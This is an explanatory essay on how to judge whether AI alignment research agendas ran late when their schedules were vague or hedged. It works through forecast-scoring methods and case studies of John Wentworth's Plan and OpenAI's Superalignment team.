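# How to Judge Whether an Alignment Research Agenda Ran Late When Its Schedule Was Vague, Hedged or Conditional

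## What makes a schedule claim scorable

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of it is organised into alignment agendas, which are sustained research programmes with a stated route to that goal. For example, one team tries to read a model's intentions from its internal workings, while another looks for mathematical guarantees that a system will stay within set limits. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews the field every year, sorted the work of 2025 into about 70 agendas. Its entries describe each agenda's "theory of change", the steps by which success would make AI safer, but have no field for a delivery date.

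Dates still matter because AI capabilities advance whether or not alignment research keeps up. People therefore treat an agenda's lateness as evidence about whether it will deliver in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), one of the oldest alignment organisations, turned from research towards public advocacy partly because, it said, alignment work "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a similar case against trying to reverse-engineer a model's inner workings. They called the returns on more than a decade of effort "roughly nonexistent" and wanted the field to put fewer resources into it. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov disputes the inference from lateness. He argues that even an agenda with no hope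 of finishing in time can be worth pursuing, because capable AI systems might one day pick it up and complete it.

Anyone arguing from an agenda's lateness has to show that it is late, and most agendas never gave a plain date. *Safety timelines*, a 2022 forum post, describes fourteen people in London who drew on a whiteboard when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), then tried to do the same for the solution to alignment. Very few had ever analysed the alignment question, and the few who gave an answer ended at 2037.

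### The five parts of a claim

A schedule claim is any public statement about when an agenda, or a step in it, will be done. To score one, a reader needs to know the event, the date, the probability, any condition, and who decides whether the claim came true. Suppose a reporter asks the head of a team that builds lie detectors for language models when the tool will be ready, and the head answers, "We will probably have this within a few years." That answer specifies almost none of the things a reader needs to score it.

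In a schedule claim, "this" could mean a prototype that works on one model or a product that AI companies run every day. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question and prefers to ask for the country's score in a named report in a named year. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* advises deciding what event counts and naming the document that would prove it. Alignment needs this care more than most subjects because researchers disagree about what solving it would look like. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike had to point out that a problem can be solvable without having been solved yet.

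"A few years" could mean three or five. Because the phrase sets no deadline, the speaker can always answer that the predicted event will happen eventually. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists this defence among the standard ways out for forecasters in trouble. "Probably" is also vague. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on context.

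The team head also named no condition, though the answer surely depended on keeping the money and the staff. An unstated condition gives the speaker another excuse for a missed date. Tetlock and colleagues observe that all else is never equal outside a laboratory, so a speaker can always find something that changed. Speakers can prevent this by fixing in advance what happens to the claim if the condition fails. For example, the prediction market question *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* becomes void if nobody has built AGI by 2050, so nobody who bet on it wins or loses.

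When no public record will settle a schedule claim, someone has to rule on it, and it helps to know who. *Safety timelines* proposed a panel of fifteen recognised experts, who would estimate how likely a proposed solution was to make advanced AI benefit humanity. *Long list of AI questions* relies on a "resolution council" that would make subjective judgments. *Competition*, a contest built around a prediction by the safety researcher Rohin Shah, instead turned the judgment into a count. It took the loose idea that leading AI researchers will come to share certain safety concerns and gave it fixed yes-or-no questions, a threshold of one half, and Shah as the judge.

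With all five parts in place, the team head's answer might run as follows:

> There is a 70% chance that by 31 December 2029 we will have published a detector that catches at least 90% of the deliberate lies in a hidden test set, with false alarms on at most 1% of honest answers. The claim is void if the team falls below ten full-time researchers. Three outside researchers, whose names we publish today, will write the test and announce the result.

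Such precision has drawbacks, since a detector could pass this test and still miss the kind of lie that people worry about, and another expert might contest the 90% figure. But the speaker chose the test and the threshold publicly and in advance. If a scorer has to choose them years later, already knowing how things turned out, each choice can bias the verdict.

Whether a target was met can depend on how the event is defined and who judges it, as one of OpenAI's own targets shows. In October 2025 the company said that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post dated 6 September, announced success "according to our measurements", and Fortune (2026) repeated that qualification. In the post, OpenAI defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take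 a skilled researcher a few days. It also disclosed that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. Those interventions are consistent with OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction, but someone who in 2025 had expected a system that finishes a day's work unaided could fairly say that it had not arrived. OpenAI may well be right about its own system, but it developed the system, wrote the definition and judged the result.

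### Forecasts, goals, plans and commitments

A scorer who mistakes what kind of claim a schedule makes will misjudge it, even if the claim has all five parts. McConnell (2006), in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, separates an estimate, which predicts how long the work will take, from a target, which describes what the business would like, and a commitment, a promise to deliver something specific by a date. The three need not match. CodeAhoy's *Software Estimates are not Targets* (2016) adds the plan, which works backwards from the target. Unlike an estimate, which should be unbiased, a plan is deliberately biased towards the target. If an upgrade should take six weeks and the target is four and a half, the plan might add people.

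For research agendas "forecast" and "goal" are the more natural words for estimate and target. The four kinds fail in different ways.

| Kind of claim | Example | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "We give a 70% chance to a working detector by 2029" | The probability was far from the outcome, or a long run of such forecasts does not match the results |
| Goal | "We aim to have a detector by 2029" | 2029 ends without a detector; the speaker misjudged nothing unless they also expected success |
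| Plan | "We will build the test in 2027 and the detector in 2028" | The team drops or delays a step, or finishes every step and still has no detector |
| Commitment | "We will release a detector by 2029" | The team does not release it, whatever the odds were at the start |

The same target can be stated as a forecast in one place and a goal in another. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling a livestream audience in October 2025 that the company thought an intern-level assistant by the following September was "plausible". This was a soft forecast. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported a written recap in which Altman called the target a goal and added that "we may totally fail". If September 2026 had passed with no intern,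 OpenAI would clearly have missed the goal, but it would be hard to say that the forecast was wrong, because plausible things often fail to happen.

Alignment research plans tend to come with caveats. The research programme PIRAMID published team-by-team targets for the next six to twelve months and warned that "none of this is set in stone". A scorer can check whether each team met its targets on time, but it would be unfair to accuse the programme of breaking a promise, since it never promised to meet them.

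The baseline matters as much as the kind of claim. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, who study software estimation, found large cost overruns in a survey, and a newspaper reported the figure. They had measured overruns against the effort that suppliers thought most likely. Budgets usually add a buffer to that, so overruns against budget were probably much smaller. The press missed the difference, and the public argument that followed was mostly about whether to believe the number. In O'Reilly's *Appendix C. Software Estimation Tips*, McConnell advises asking whether any single figure is an estimate or a target, and then asking for its probability.

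### Scoring a probability

If a forecast includes a probability, part of judging it is arithmetic. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both.

Take the 70% claim about the detector. If the detector arrives on time, the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the log score is −ln 0.7 = 0.36. If it does not, the Brier score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, and since the forecaster gave only 30% to that outcome, the log score is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. Someone who says 50% to everything gets 0.25 and 0.69 every time. (Some versions of the Brier formula, such as the one in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), add up the squared gaps for both possible outcomes,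 which doubles the figures for a yes-or-no question.)

Both scores are strictly proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating what they really believe. Suppose the team head privately believes 70%. Stating 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 90% to impress a funder gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse, and a cautious 50% also gives 0.25. In general, if the true belief is q and the stated figure is p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when p equals q. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) does the same calculation for an honest 60% claim and gets 0.24. The expected log score is also best at the honest 70%, where it is 0.61, compared with 0.76 at 90% and 0.69 at 50%.

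The Brier and log scores treat extreme confidence differently. A failed claim made at 99% confidence scores 0.98 on Brier, close to the maximum of 1, and 4.61 on log. At 100% confidence, a failed claim's log score is infinite. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reports that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses Brier and Metaculus uses log.

A bare verdict of "late" or "on time" is a crude score. It resembles what *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) calls the zero–one loss, which depends only on whether a probability was above or below one half. If a deadline is missed, a leader who gave a 51% chance of meeting it gets the same score as one who gave 99%, though the second was much further off.

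A single score is still weak evidence about a forecaster. People usually want to know whether someone is calibrated, meaning that the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. One event cannot show that, and ten hardly can. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent claims at 70% will see five or fewer come true about 15% of the time, by luck alone. If only half of a hundred such claims came true, that would be strong evidence of overconfidence. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* likewise puts the number of questions needed to tell forecasters apart reliably at around 100. Philip Tetlock's study of expert political judgment gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, or roughly a hundred each.

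The leader of an alignment agenda may make only two or three dated claims in a career, and they are seldom independent, since one setback can delay them all. Their scores can show that a particular claim went badly, but they are too little evidence to conclude that the person is a bad forecaster.

### Three ways to miss

"It ran late" can mean that the event happened after the date, that it never happened, or that the team changed what it was trying to do and no one was still aiming for the original event. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind changed its aims in this way in 2025. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that the team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for work that it could test on current models.

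These histories support different conclusions about an agenda. A result that arrives two years late suggests that the leaders misjudged the effort but had a workable idea. If the result never arrives, the idea is in doubt, although a team that lost its funding may never have tested it. A changed target is the hardest to interpret, because dropping an approach that isn't working can be good research management or a way to avoid recording a failure. In each case the original claim still has an outcome, and a new target with a date is a second claim with its own deadline.

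The day after a missed deadline, a scorer can say that the event did not happen by the date, but has to wait to learn whether the work was late or had failed. Before the deadline, a scorer cannot yet say that it was missed, however slow the work looks.

### From wording to verdict

To judge whether an agenda ran late, an evaluator needs to know what its leaders said, word for word, and on what date, what a careful listener could have taken those words to mean at the time, and what happened. The evaluator can then determine which verdicts hold on every fair reading of the words.

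The lie-detector answer shows how the last question works. "This" could mean a prototype or a product in daily use, and "a few years" could mean three or five, which makes four readings. Suppose the prototype worked after four years and companies adopted it after six. The team was on time if the answer meant a prototype within five years, but late on the other three readings. Anyone who says the agenda did or didn't run late has therefore picked a reading. If the prototype had taken seven years, the team would have been late on all four readings, and the vagueness of the original sentence would no longer be an excuse.

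## John Wentworth's Plan: medians, odds and a five-year expectation

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly with one collaborator, David Lorell, has published an unusually full record of schedule claims. In December 2021 he posted *The Plan*, a Q&A about his research priorities, and he reported on it every December up to 2025. His agenda is to understand abstraction, the process by which very different minds reduce a complicated world to concepts such as "tree" or "temperature". Researchers would then use the resulting theory to find the concepts inside an AI and redirect its goals towards something people want.

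Wentworth hedged almost everything he said about timing, and he hedged it in different ways. The table gives the hedges in his own words.

| Claim | Hedge | Falls due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Plan succeeds | "Better than a 50/50 chance of working in time" | Before AGI becomes deadly | Open |
| AGI arrives | "My median is maybe 10-15 years" | Even odds by some point in 2031–2036 | Open |
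| The whole field comes to share a paradigm | "in the next ~5 years" | About December 2026 | No sign of it; Wentworth largely gave up hope in 2024 |
| Wentworth has a paradigm of his own | "at the very least I expect to have a workable paradigm" | About December 2026 | Depends on "workable" |
| Efficient algorithms are "demo-ready" | "What I actually expect/hope" | End of June 2022 | Missed |
| The Plan takes about eight years | "I privately estimated" | About December 2029 | Open; public only since December 2022 |
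| The field converges on decoding neural networks | "my 40% confidence guess" | December 2023 to December 2024 | False on the natural reading |

Wentworth posted his latest yearly report on 31 December 2025. The last three all appeared in the final days of December, so a 2026 report is not yet due, although the five years end this month. The work continues. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, Duleba (2026) describes starting full-time alignment research in January 2026 and working with Wentworth on "natural abstractions", his name for concepts that many kinds of mind would arrive at independently.

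### The algorithms due by June 2022

Wentworth gave a firm calendar date for only one of the claims. He wrote that he would "expect/hope" to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. Engineers would then apply them to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, while he moved on to other things.

In December 2022 Wentworth reported that this "basically didn't happen". He had tried and failed to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated world of cells on a grid, although a more limited version worked on a small image-generating network. He had also spent much of the year on conferences, workshops and training other researchers.

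In the 2022 post, he repeated only half of his hedge, writing that he had been "hoping" to have the algorithms and leaving out "expect." An expectation is a forecast and a hope is closer to a goal, so the missing word affects what we can infer about his judgment. If he expected the algorithms by June, he misjudged the work, but if he only hoped for them, he may have known that the odds were poor. The date passed without the algorithms, so he missed it on either reading. Wentworth raised the miss himself and doesn't seem to have been trying to soften the record, but a scorer who started from the 2022 post would have recorded a weaker claim than the one he made.

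Wentworth later judged similar results more harshly because his standard had changed. In late 2023 and early 2024, he and Lorell spent three to four months rushing to build an image editor based on the theory. It did not work very well, and they came to see the project as a major mistake because it taught them so little. When a reader asked how this fit with the success of 2022, Wentworth answered that the two sets of results were about equally good. In 2022 he had been satisfied if he could move anything in an image in a natural way, whereas in 2024 he wanted to move one person's head. Anyone who compared only his verdicts, "quite well" in 2022 and a failure in 2024, would have concluded that the research had gone backwards.

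### A paradigm in about five years

In 2021 Wentworth thought that alignment researchers did not yet know which questions to ask or which tools would answer them. He expected the field to have "a general roadmap and toolset" within about five years. He based this estimate on eyeballing the rate of progress and on a gut feeling about how close the right ideas were. One route he sketched was a tool that measures abstractions inside a trained model, which he compared to the arrival of the thermometer in the study of heat. The other was a set of theorems about which internal structures training and evolution tend to favour.

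His optimism about the whole agenda depended heavily on this shift. In his first progress report, in December 2022, he wrote that he and two other theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had ended up working on roughly the same problem, and that interpretability researchers were approaching it from the experimental side. The paradigm seemed to him to be forming "somewhat faster than expected", so anyone grading the claim from that report would have marked it ahead of schedule. Two years later, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he called his hope for the shift "basically dead", though he allowed that there had been "some degree of paradigm formation".

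His 2024 concession was a revised forecast and left the outcome open, since the field still had two years to come together. The outside evidence suggests that it did not. Arb Research needed about 70 agendas to describe the work of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a shared roadmap. An outside review of the field lists Wentworth's line of work as *Natural abstractions* and estimates that one to ten full-time researchers pursue it. That figure is weaker evidence, because the field could have settled on a paradigm unrelated to his work. The "~" in "~5 years" gives a lenient scorer some reason to wait until 2027, but the field-wide claim has almost certainly failed, because a field this divided would have to unite very quickly.

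The fallback is harder to score. Wentworth said that "at the very least" he expected to have a workable paradigm himself, and that whether anyone else adopted it was a more open question. Low adoption therefore doesn't count against him, but lacking a workable paradigm would. In 2021 he had described fairly clearly what was missing. Researchers did not know which questions mattered most, which approximations worked, what they could safely ignore, or how to break the problem into parts.

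*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), his joint report with Lorell, shows progress on some of these. They had two approaches, one starting from the physical world and the other from the inside of trained networks. Their central piece of mathematics, which they call natural latents, gives conditions for picking out the summary of a system that different observers should agree on. For a gas in a box, collisions between molecules soon wipe out almost everything an observer could know except the energy, the number of molecules and the volume, so a human and a superintelligence would both use those quantities.

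But the update also lists many gaps. Wentworth and Lorell did not know how minds should represent the information that natural latents pick out, how to derive the laws that connect high-level quantities, or how to reconstruct fine detail from a summary. They understood even less about what happens inside trained networks. Their main task was to find "the next foothold", and they did not yet know what it would look like.

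Wentworth can reasonably say that he has a workable paradigm if that means knowing which questions to ask, but by the end of 2025 he had not reported having tools that answer those questions by experiment. The stricter definition, which requires such tools, fits his 2021 text better, because he described the coming change there as the point at which researchers could investigate key questions empirically and get proper feedback. At the end of 2024 he wrote that his source of such feedback was not really up and running. Outsiders also have trouble checking his progress because, as Duleba found, he keeps a lot of the theory in his head and has never properly written it down.

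### A guess at 40%

In December 2022 Wentworth added a forecast, with 40% probability, that within one to two years the field would "converge toward primarily working on" decoding the internal language of neural networks. That window closed in December 2024 at the latest.

The natural reading of the forecast emphasizes "primarily", and on that reading it was wrong, because decoding networks did not become the field's main work. Wentworth's remarks at the end of 2024 support this judgment. He had lost hope of a shared paradigm, and he thought interpretability researchers were making a mistake by concentrating on language models when image models would have taught them more. Interpretability did grow in those years, so someone who emphasizes "converge toward" could still call the forecast true.

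Wentworth gave convergence a 40% chance. If it did not happen, his Brier score is (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 and his log score is −ln 0.6 = 0.51, both better than the 0.25 and 0.69 he would have received for saying 50%. If it did happen, his scores are 0.36 and 0.92. A lenient judge who counts the growth of interpretability as convergence therefore makes Wentworth's scores worse.

Wentworth thought the field probably wouldn't converge within two years, but a retelling can easily lose this. For example, "Wentworth guessed that the field would converge within two years, and it didn't" sounds like a failed prediction. His yearly reports also contain far too few numbers to test his calibration.

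### What "in time" means

The main claim of *The Plan* gives a probability of success "in time" but no date. "In time" means before AGI kills everyone, so the deadline depends on AI companies as much as on Wentworth. If they build dangerous AGI in 2029 and his work is unfinished, the plan will have failed after eight years. But if they take until 2060, he could finish in 2055 and still be in time.

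His three main numbers can be checked against one another with a simple model. Suppose that the research and AGI each have a constant chance of arriving in any year, and that neither affects the other. The chance that the research arrives first is then

> (AGI's median) ÷ (AGI's median + the research's median).

With Wentworth's private estimate of eight years for the research, and 10 to 15 years for AGI, this gives a chance of 56% to 65%, which fits "better than 50/50". If the research had needed a median of 20 years, the chance would have been 33% to 43%. His public odds therefore implied that his research would move faster than AI development, though he never put it that way.

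He has since lowered the odds. At the end of 2022 he was slightly more optimistic than before, but two years later he put the chance of a good outcome "definitely below 50%". That estimate includes good outcomes that don't depend on his plan, so the chance of one through his plan must also be below half. As for other routes, in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) he repeated an earlier estimate of roughly 10% that ordinary training methods would "just work".

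Lowering the odds was reasonable, because much of Wentworth's optimism had rested on a field-wide shift that he could no longer count on. The 2021 forecast will still be scored at its original odds if it ever resolves. That score will be imprecise, because "better than 50/50" covers everything from 51% to 99%. If the plan fails, the Brier score will be somewhere between 0.26 and 0.98.

The arrival of AGI might not settle the matter either. Survival would not show that the plan had worked, because something else might have saved everyone. It is also unclear what counts as the plan. Wentworth said that if AGI came within about 18 to 24 months, he would stop pursuing basic understanding and "slap something together" from whatever he had, and he repeated this rule in 2023. If that improvised system kept an AI safe, he could fairly claim success, though a critic could fairly object that he had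 never produced the theory. By 2023 he had also changed the plan's aim from making an AI learn human values to finding out which goals an AI's own concepts can express.

The AGI median of 10 to 15 years is equally hard to refute, because an event is as likely to come before a median as after it. Wentworth called it a gut estimate and gave more detail in December 2022, when he put 20% to 30% on AGI within about five years. If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, it will be several years earlier than his median but still an outcome he gave a fair chance.

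By December 2024 his forecast depended on whether excitement about the latest reasoning models was overblown. If it was, he thought AGI was perhaps ten years away and another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, was likely in the next year or so. If not, he thought AI might be able to improve itself within two to three years. No winter came in 2025 or 2026. He had predicted one only if the excitement was overblown, so its absence could mean either that the excitement was justified or that his forecast was wrong. The 2025 update gives no new odds or AGI estimate, and a reader asked in the comments how his timeline had changed.

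### How a median became a promise

The Bayesian Conspiracy podcast interviewed Wentworth in January 2023. According to the blurb for the episode, *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth*, he "thinks we can align AI. In 10-15 years", with a probability above 50/50. Both numbers come from *The Plan*, but the blurb turned his median of 10 to 15 years for the arrival of AGI into a timeline for solving alignment.

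The two versions can lead to opposite verdicts. If AGI arrives in 2030 and Wentworth completes his theory in 2034, he will be on schedule by the blurb but four years too late by his own claim. If he finishes in 2040 and AGI arrives in 2045, he will have missed the blurb's deadline by at least two years but succeeded in what he set out to do.

Less than two months before the podcast, Wentworth had also written about the AGI estimate as if it were a deadline for his research. He said the prospect of a new paradigm was why he had been so optimistic about solving alignment "in the next 10-15 (well, now 9-14) years". This makes sense as shorthand, because if AGI is expected in 10 to 15 years, a plan that has to work before AGI arrives has roughly that long. But the shorthand drops the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, which was the reason for saying "in time".

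A scorer should judge the original claim by its 2021 wording and treat the 2022 sentence as a separate, looser claim. If alignment is still unsolved in 2037, someone could fairly quote the later sentence against Wentworth, but not say that *The Plan* had promised a solution by then.

A commenter who summarised the 2022 report changed "~5 years" to "4-5 years" and left out Wentworth's fallback about a paradigm of his own. Anyone relying on that summary would judge the claim late a year too soon, and would score only the part that has most clearly failed.

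### The estimate that came out a year later

Wentworth revealed in December 2022 that his gut feeling a year earlier had been more optimistic than anything in *The Plan*. He had privately expected the work to take about eight years, with three for the core theory and five for making it work in practice. His public odds were lower than that estimate implied because he had allowed for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. He added that progress so far matched the eight-year estimate or was slightly ahead of it.

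No outsider could have checked the estimate before he disclosed it. Someone who reveals a private forecast after a year of good progress may be remembering it accurately, or may have adjusted it without noticing. People are also more likely to mention old estimates that have held up. For these reasons, the first year's progress should not count in favor of the eight-year estimate.

When Wentworth published the estimate in December 2022, he counted down to seven years remaining, which made it an ordinary public forecast with an end date around December 2029. A scorer can hold him to that date, whatever he really thought in 2021.

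Readers can also hold Wentworth too strictly to his five-year expectation. He said that things usually go worse than his gut expects, so finishing in ten years would be late by that estimate but would not surprise him.

The schedule can be checked earlier because it separates theory from practice. Three years for the core theory would have ended in December 2024. A year later, Wentworth and Lorell still described natural latents as the "first core mathematical piece" of the future theory and were looking for the next one. That looks like an overrun, although Wentworth had said that theory and practice would overlap and never gave a separate date for finishing the theory.

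At the end of 2024, Wentworth came closest to saying that the work was late. He wrote that earlier that year he and Lorell had estimated they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel "basically on track". He thought such an increase was plausible, because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. But he did not explain what "on track" meant. If it meant the eight-year estimate, about five years remained, and the remaining work would have taken 15 to 20 years at their current pace, for a total of 18 to 23 years.

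A year later a reader cited the productivity estimate and commented that Wentworth did not seem to be making much progress relative to how close he believed he was. The reader thought Wentworth was jumping from a few examples to a general theory, and that it would be better to work up more slowly through many particular cases. Another commenter agreed and thought the work showed a somewhat better understanding of very simple cases. The first reader admitted they had not followed the research in detail since the summer of 2024, so the comment is weak evidence about what Wentworth had achieved. Its method of scoring is still sound, because it compares his progress with a standard he had set himself.

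### What five unfinished years prove

The eight-year estimate has three years left. When a medical study ends with some patients still alive, researchers know that those patients survived at least that long, but not how much longer they will live. Statisticians call such records censored. A schedule claim is likewise censored if its time has not run out, or if the work stopped before anyone could learn how long it would have taken.

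Censored claims still carry some information, because a long wait is more likely if the work is slow. Suppose that the plan has the same chance of success every year, however long it has already taken. If the median is m years, the chance that it remains unfinished after t years is

> (1/2)^(t/m).

If Wentworth's eight years is the median, the chance that the work would still be unfinished after five is (1/2)^(5/8), or 65%. For a sceptic with a median of 20 years, which is about what Wentworth's own productivity estimate could imply, the chance is (1/2)^(5/20), or 84%. On either estimate, the work was more likely than not to be unfinished in December 2026.

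The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the sceptic, is 84% divided by 65%, or about 1.3. For someone who began with even odds, multiplying those odds by 1.3 raises the sceptic's chance of being right from 50% to 56%. For someone who began by favouring Wentworth two to one, it rises from 33% to 39%.

Five years without a finished result is weak evidence even for a critic who was sure that the plan could never succeed. That critic gave an unfinished result a probability of 100%, compared with 65% under the plan's forecast, so the evidence favours the critic by a factor of about 1.5. The five years alone can't favour any rival view by more than that. For the evidence to favour the 20-year sceptic by ten to one, the wait would have to last about 44 years.

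These figures assume that success is equally likely every year, which suits work that depends on a lucky insight. Many projects are more predictable. If a builder says a kitchen will take six weeks, give or take a few days, nobody learns much from seeing it unfinished after four weeks, but if it is still unfinished after nine, something has clearly gone wrong.

A distribution can be peaked in the same way, with most of its probability close to the median. Suppose Wentworth's forecast for the finishing date is a bell curve centred on eight years with a standard deviation of two, and the sceptic's is centred on 20 years with a standard deviation of five. The table compares how strongly an unfinished plan would favour the sceptic's forecast.

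| Years without a finished result | Same chance every year | Peaked around the median |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 to 1 | 1.07 to 1 |
| 8 | 1.5 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 12 | 1.9 to 1 | 42 to 1 |

With the peaked curves, a five-year wait is even weaker evidence than before, because neither Wentworth nor the sceptic expected a result so soon. After eight years, each further year counts for much more. By the twelfth year, Wentworth's curve gives only a 2% chance that the work is still unfinished, while the sceptic's gives 95%. The same delay is therefore much stronger evidence against a confident forecast than against one that allowed for a wide range of dates.

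The core theory is more informative at this stage because its three years have run out. Suppose it was still unfinished after four years, as the 2025 update suggests, and the sceptic's figure for it is stretched in the same proportion, from 3 years to 7.5. If each forecast gives the theory a constant chance of being finished each year, the evidence favours the sceptic by 1.7 to 1. If the forecasts are equally peaked curves instead, it favours the sceptic by about 11 to 1. Multiplying these ratios by the ones for the whole plan would count some evidence twice, because the plan can't be finished while the theory is unfinished. The 11 to 1 ratio also assumes more precision than Wentworth claimed when he gave his rough split of three years and five.

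## OpenAI's Superalignment team: a four-year goal that depended on resources

Wentworth's schedule depended mainly on how quickly he and one collaborator made progress. OpenAI's Superalignment schedule also depended on a huge amount of computing power, which only the company could provide. *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) set OpenAI the goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence means AI much smarter than any human. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a new team to pursue the goal.

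The team planned to have AI do most of the work. They would build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and check that they could trust it. Then they would run it on a very large scale to find out how to align smarter systems. OpenAI pledged computing power for this over the four years, in the amount of "20% of the compute we've secured to date."

OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said that it was "not guaranteed to succeed" but was optimistic. It gave no probability of success. In a footnote, it said that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved. This partly identified who would judge success, but OpenAI did not say how to find out what that community thought or how much of it had to agree.

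### What Leike added in interviews

That summer, Leike told the podcaster Daniel Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the deadline was "mid-2027", and he gave two checkpoints. After two years the team should know which techniques would align the automated researcher, and the remaining work should be overwhelmingly engineering. After three years the team should be mostly done with the automated researcher, "assuming the capabilities are there". He added that if AI progress was too slow for that, the project might take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent.

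Leike was less consistent about what counted as finishing. When Filan asked whether the goal was only to build the automated researcher, Leike said no, the team also had to use it to solve the alignment of much smarter systems. But he told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that aligning a vastly smarter system was "not the problem that we fundamentally need to solve", and that perhaps no human alive could solve it. Humans only had to align the next system, he said, which would then help align the one after. If OpenAI had only a trustworthy automated researcher in June 2027, it would have missed the goal as Leike explained it to Filan, but could reasonably be said to have met the goal as he explained it to Wiblin.

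Leike also put the chance that "some version of the plan" would succeed at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan had just pointed out that a play-money prediction market gave the project 15%, and Leike replied that the market's question was about success within four years, which could be much harder. His 85% therefore has no date. If the 2027 deadline passes without a solution, scoring the 85% against that deadline would give Leike a Brier score of 0.72, on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst, for a forecast he didn't make. The market's 15% would score 0.02.

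He came closest to a forecast for the four years when he told Wiblin that OpenAI had wanted "an ambitious deadline that we still think we could actually meet". This implies that the chance of meeting it was above zero but gives little indication of how high it was.

### Ten months later

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his own two days later. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

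For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn (2024), spoke to six people familiar with the team, who all said it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reset its compute budget every quarter and gave the team a much smaller share, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. The team published research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

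Kahn's sources were anonymous, and several feared for their jobs or their shares, but later reporting supports their account. In *OpenAI #16*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes a 2026 New Yorker investigation in which four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its resources at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. The investigation also reports that Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI kept the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

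### Twenty per cent of what?

Whether OpenAI broke its pledge depends on three things that the announcement left open or people later changed: the amount of compute, the timing and who would get it.

The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", which Leike explained as everything the company could use in July 2023 plus what it had on order. That amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller part of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. Many people missed this. That same month, Liron Shapira wrote in the opinion piece *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* that OpenAI would give the team 20% of its compute, which sounds like an amount that grows with the company.

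One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and much more later. If the compute OpenAI had secured could do 100 units of work a year, 20% every year would come to 80 units over the four years, and 5% a year would come to only 20. OpenAI could also reach 20 by supplying one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. If the pledge allowed that schedule, nobody could prove it broken before July 2027.

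The low figures in the New Yorker can even be consistent with an equal split of 5% a year. If OpenAI's total compute had grown to two and a half times the amount it had secured in July 2023, 2% of the new total would equal 5% of the old one. But if OpenAI had been quietly keeping to such a plan, it could easily have shown Leike the schedule. Instead, according to the New Yorker, Murati told him that the promise had been unrealistic all along. That makes the generous readings hard to believe, at least as a description of what OpenAI intended for the team.

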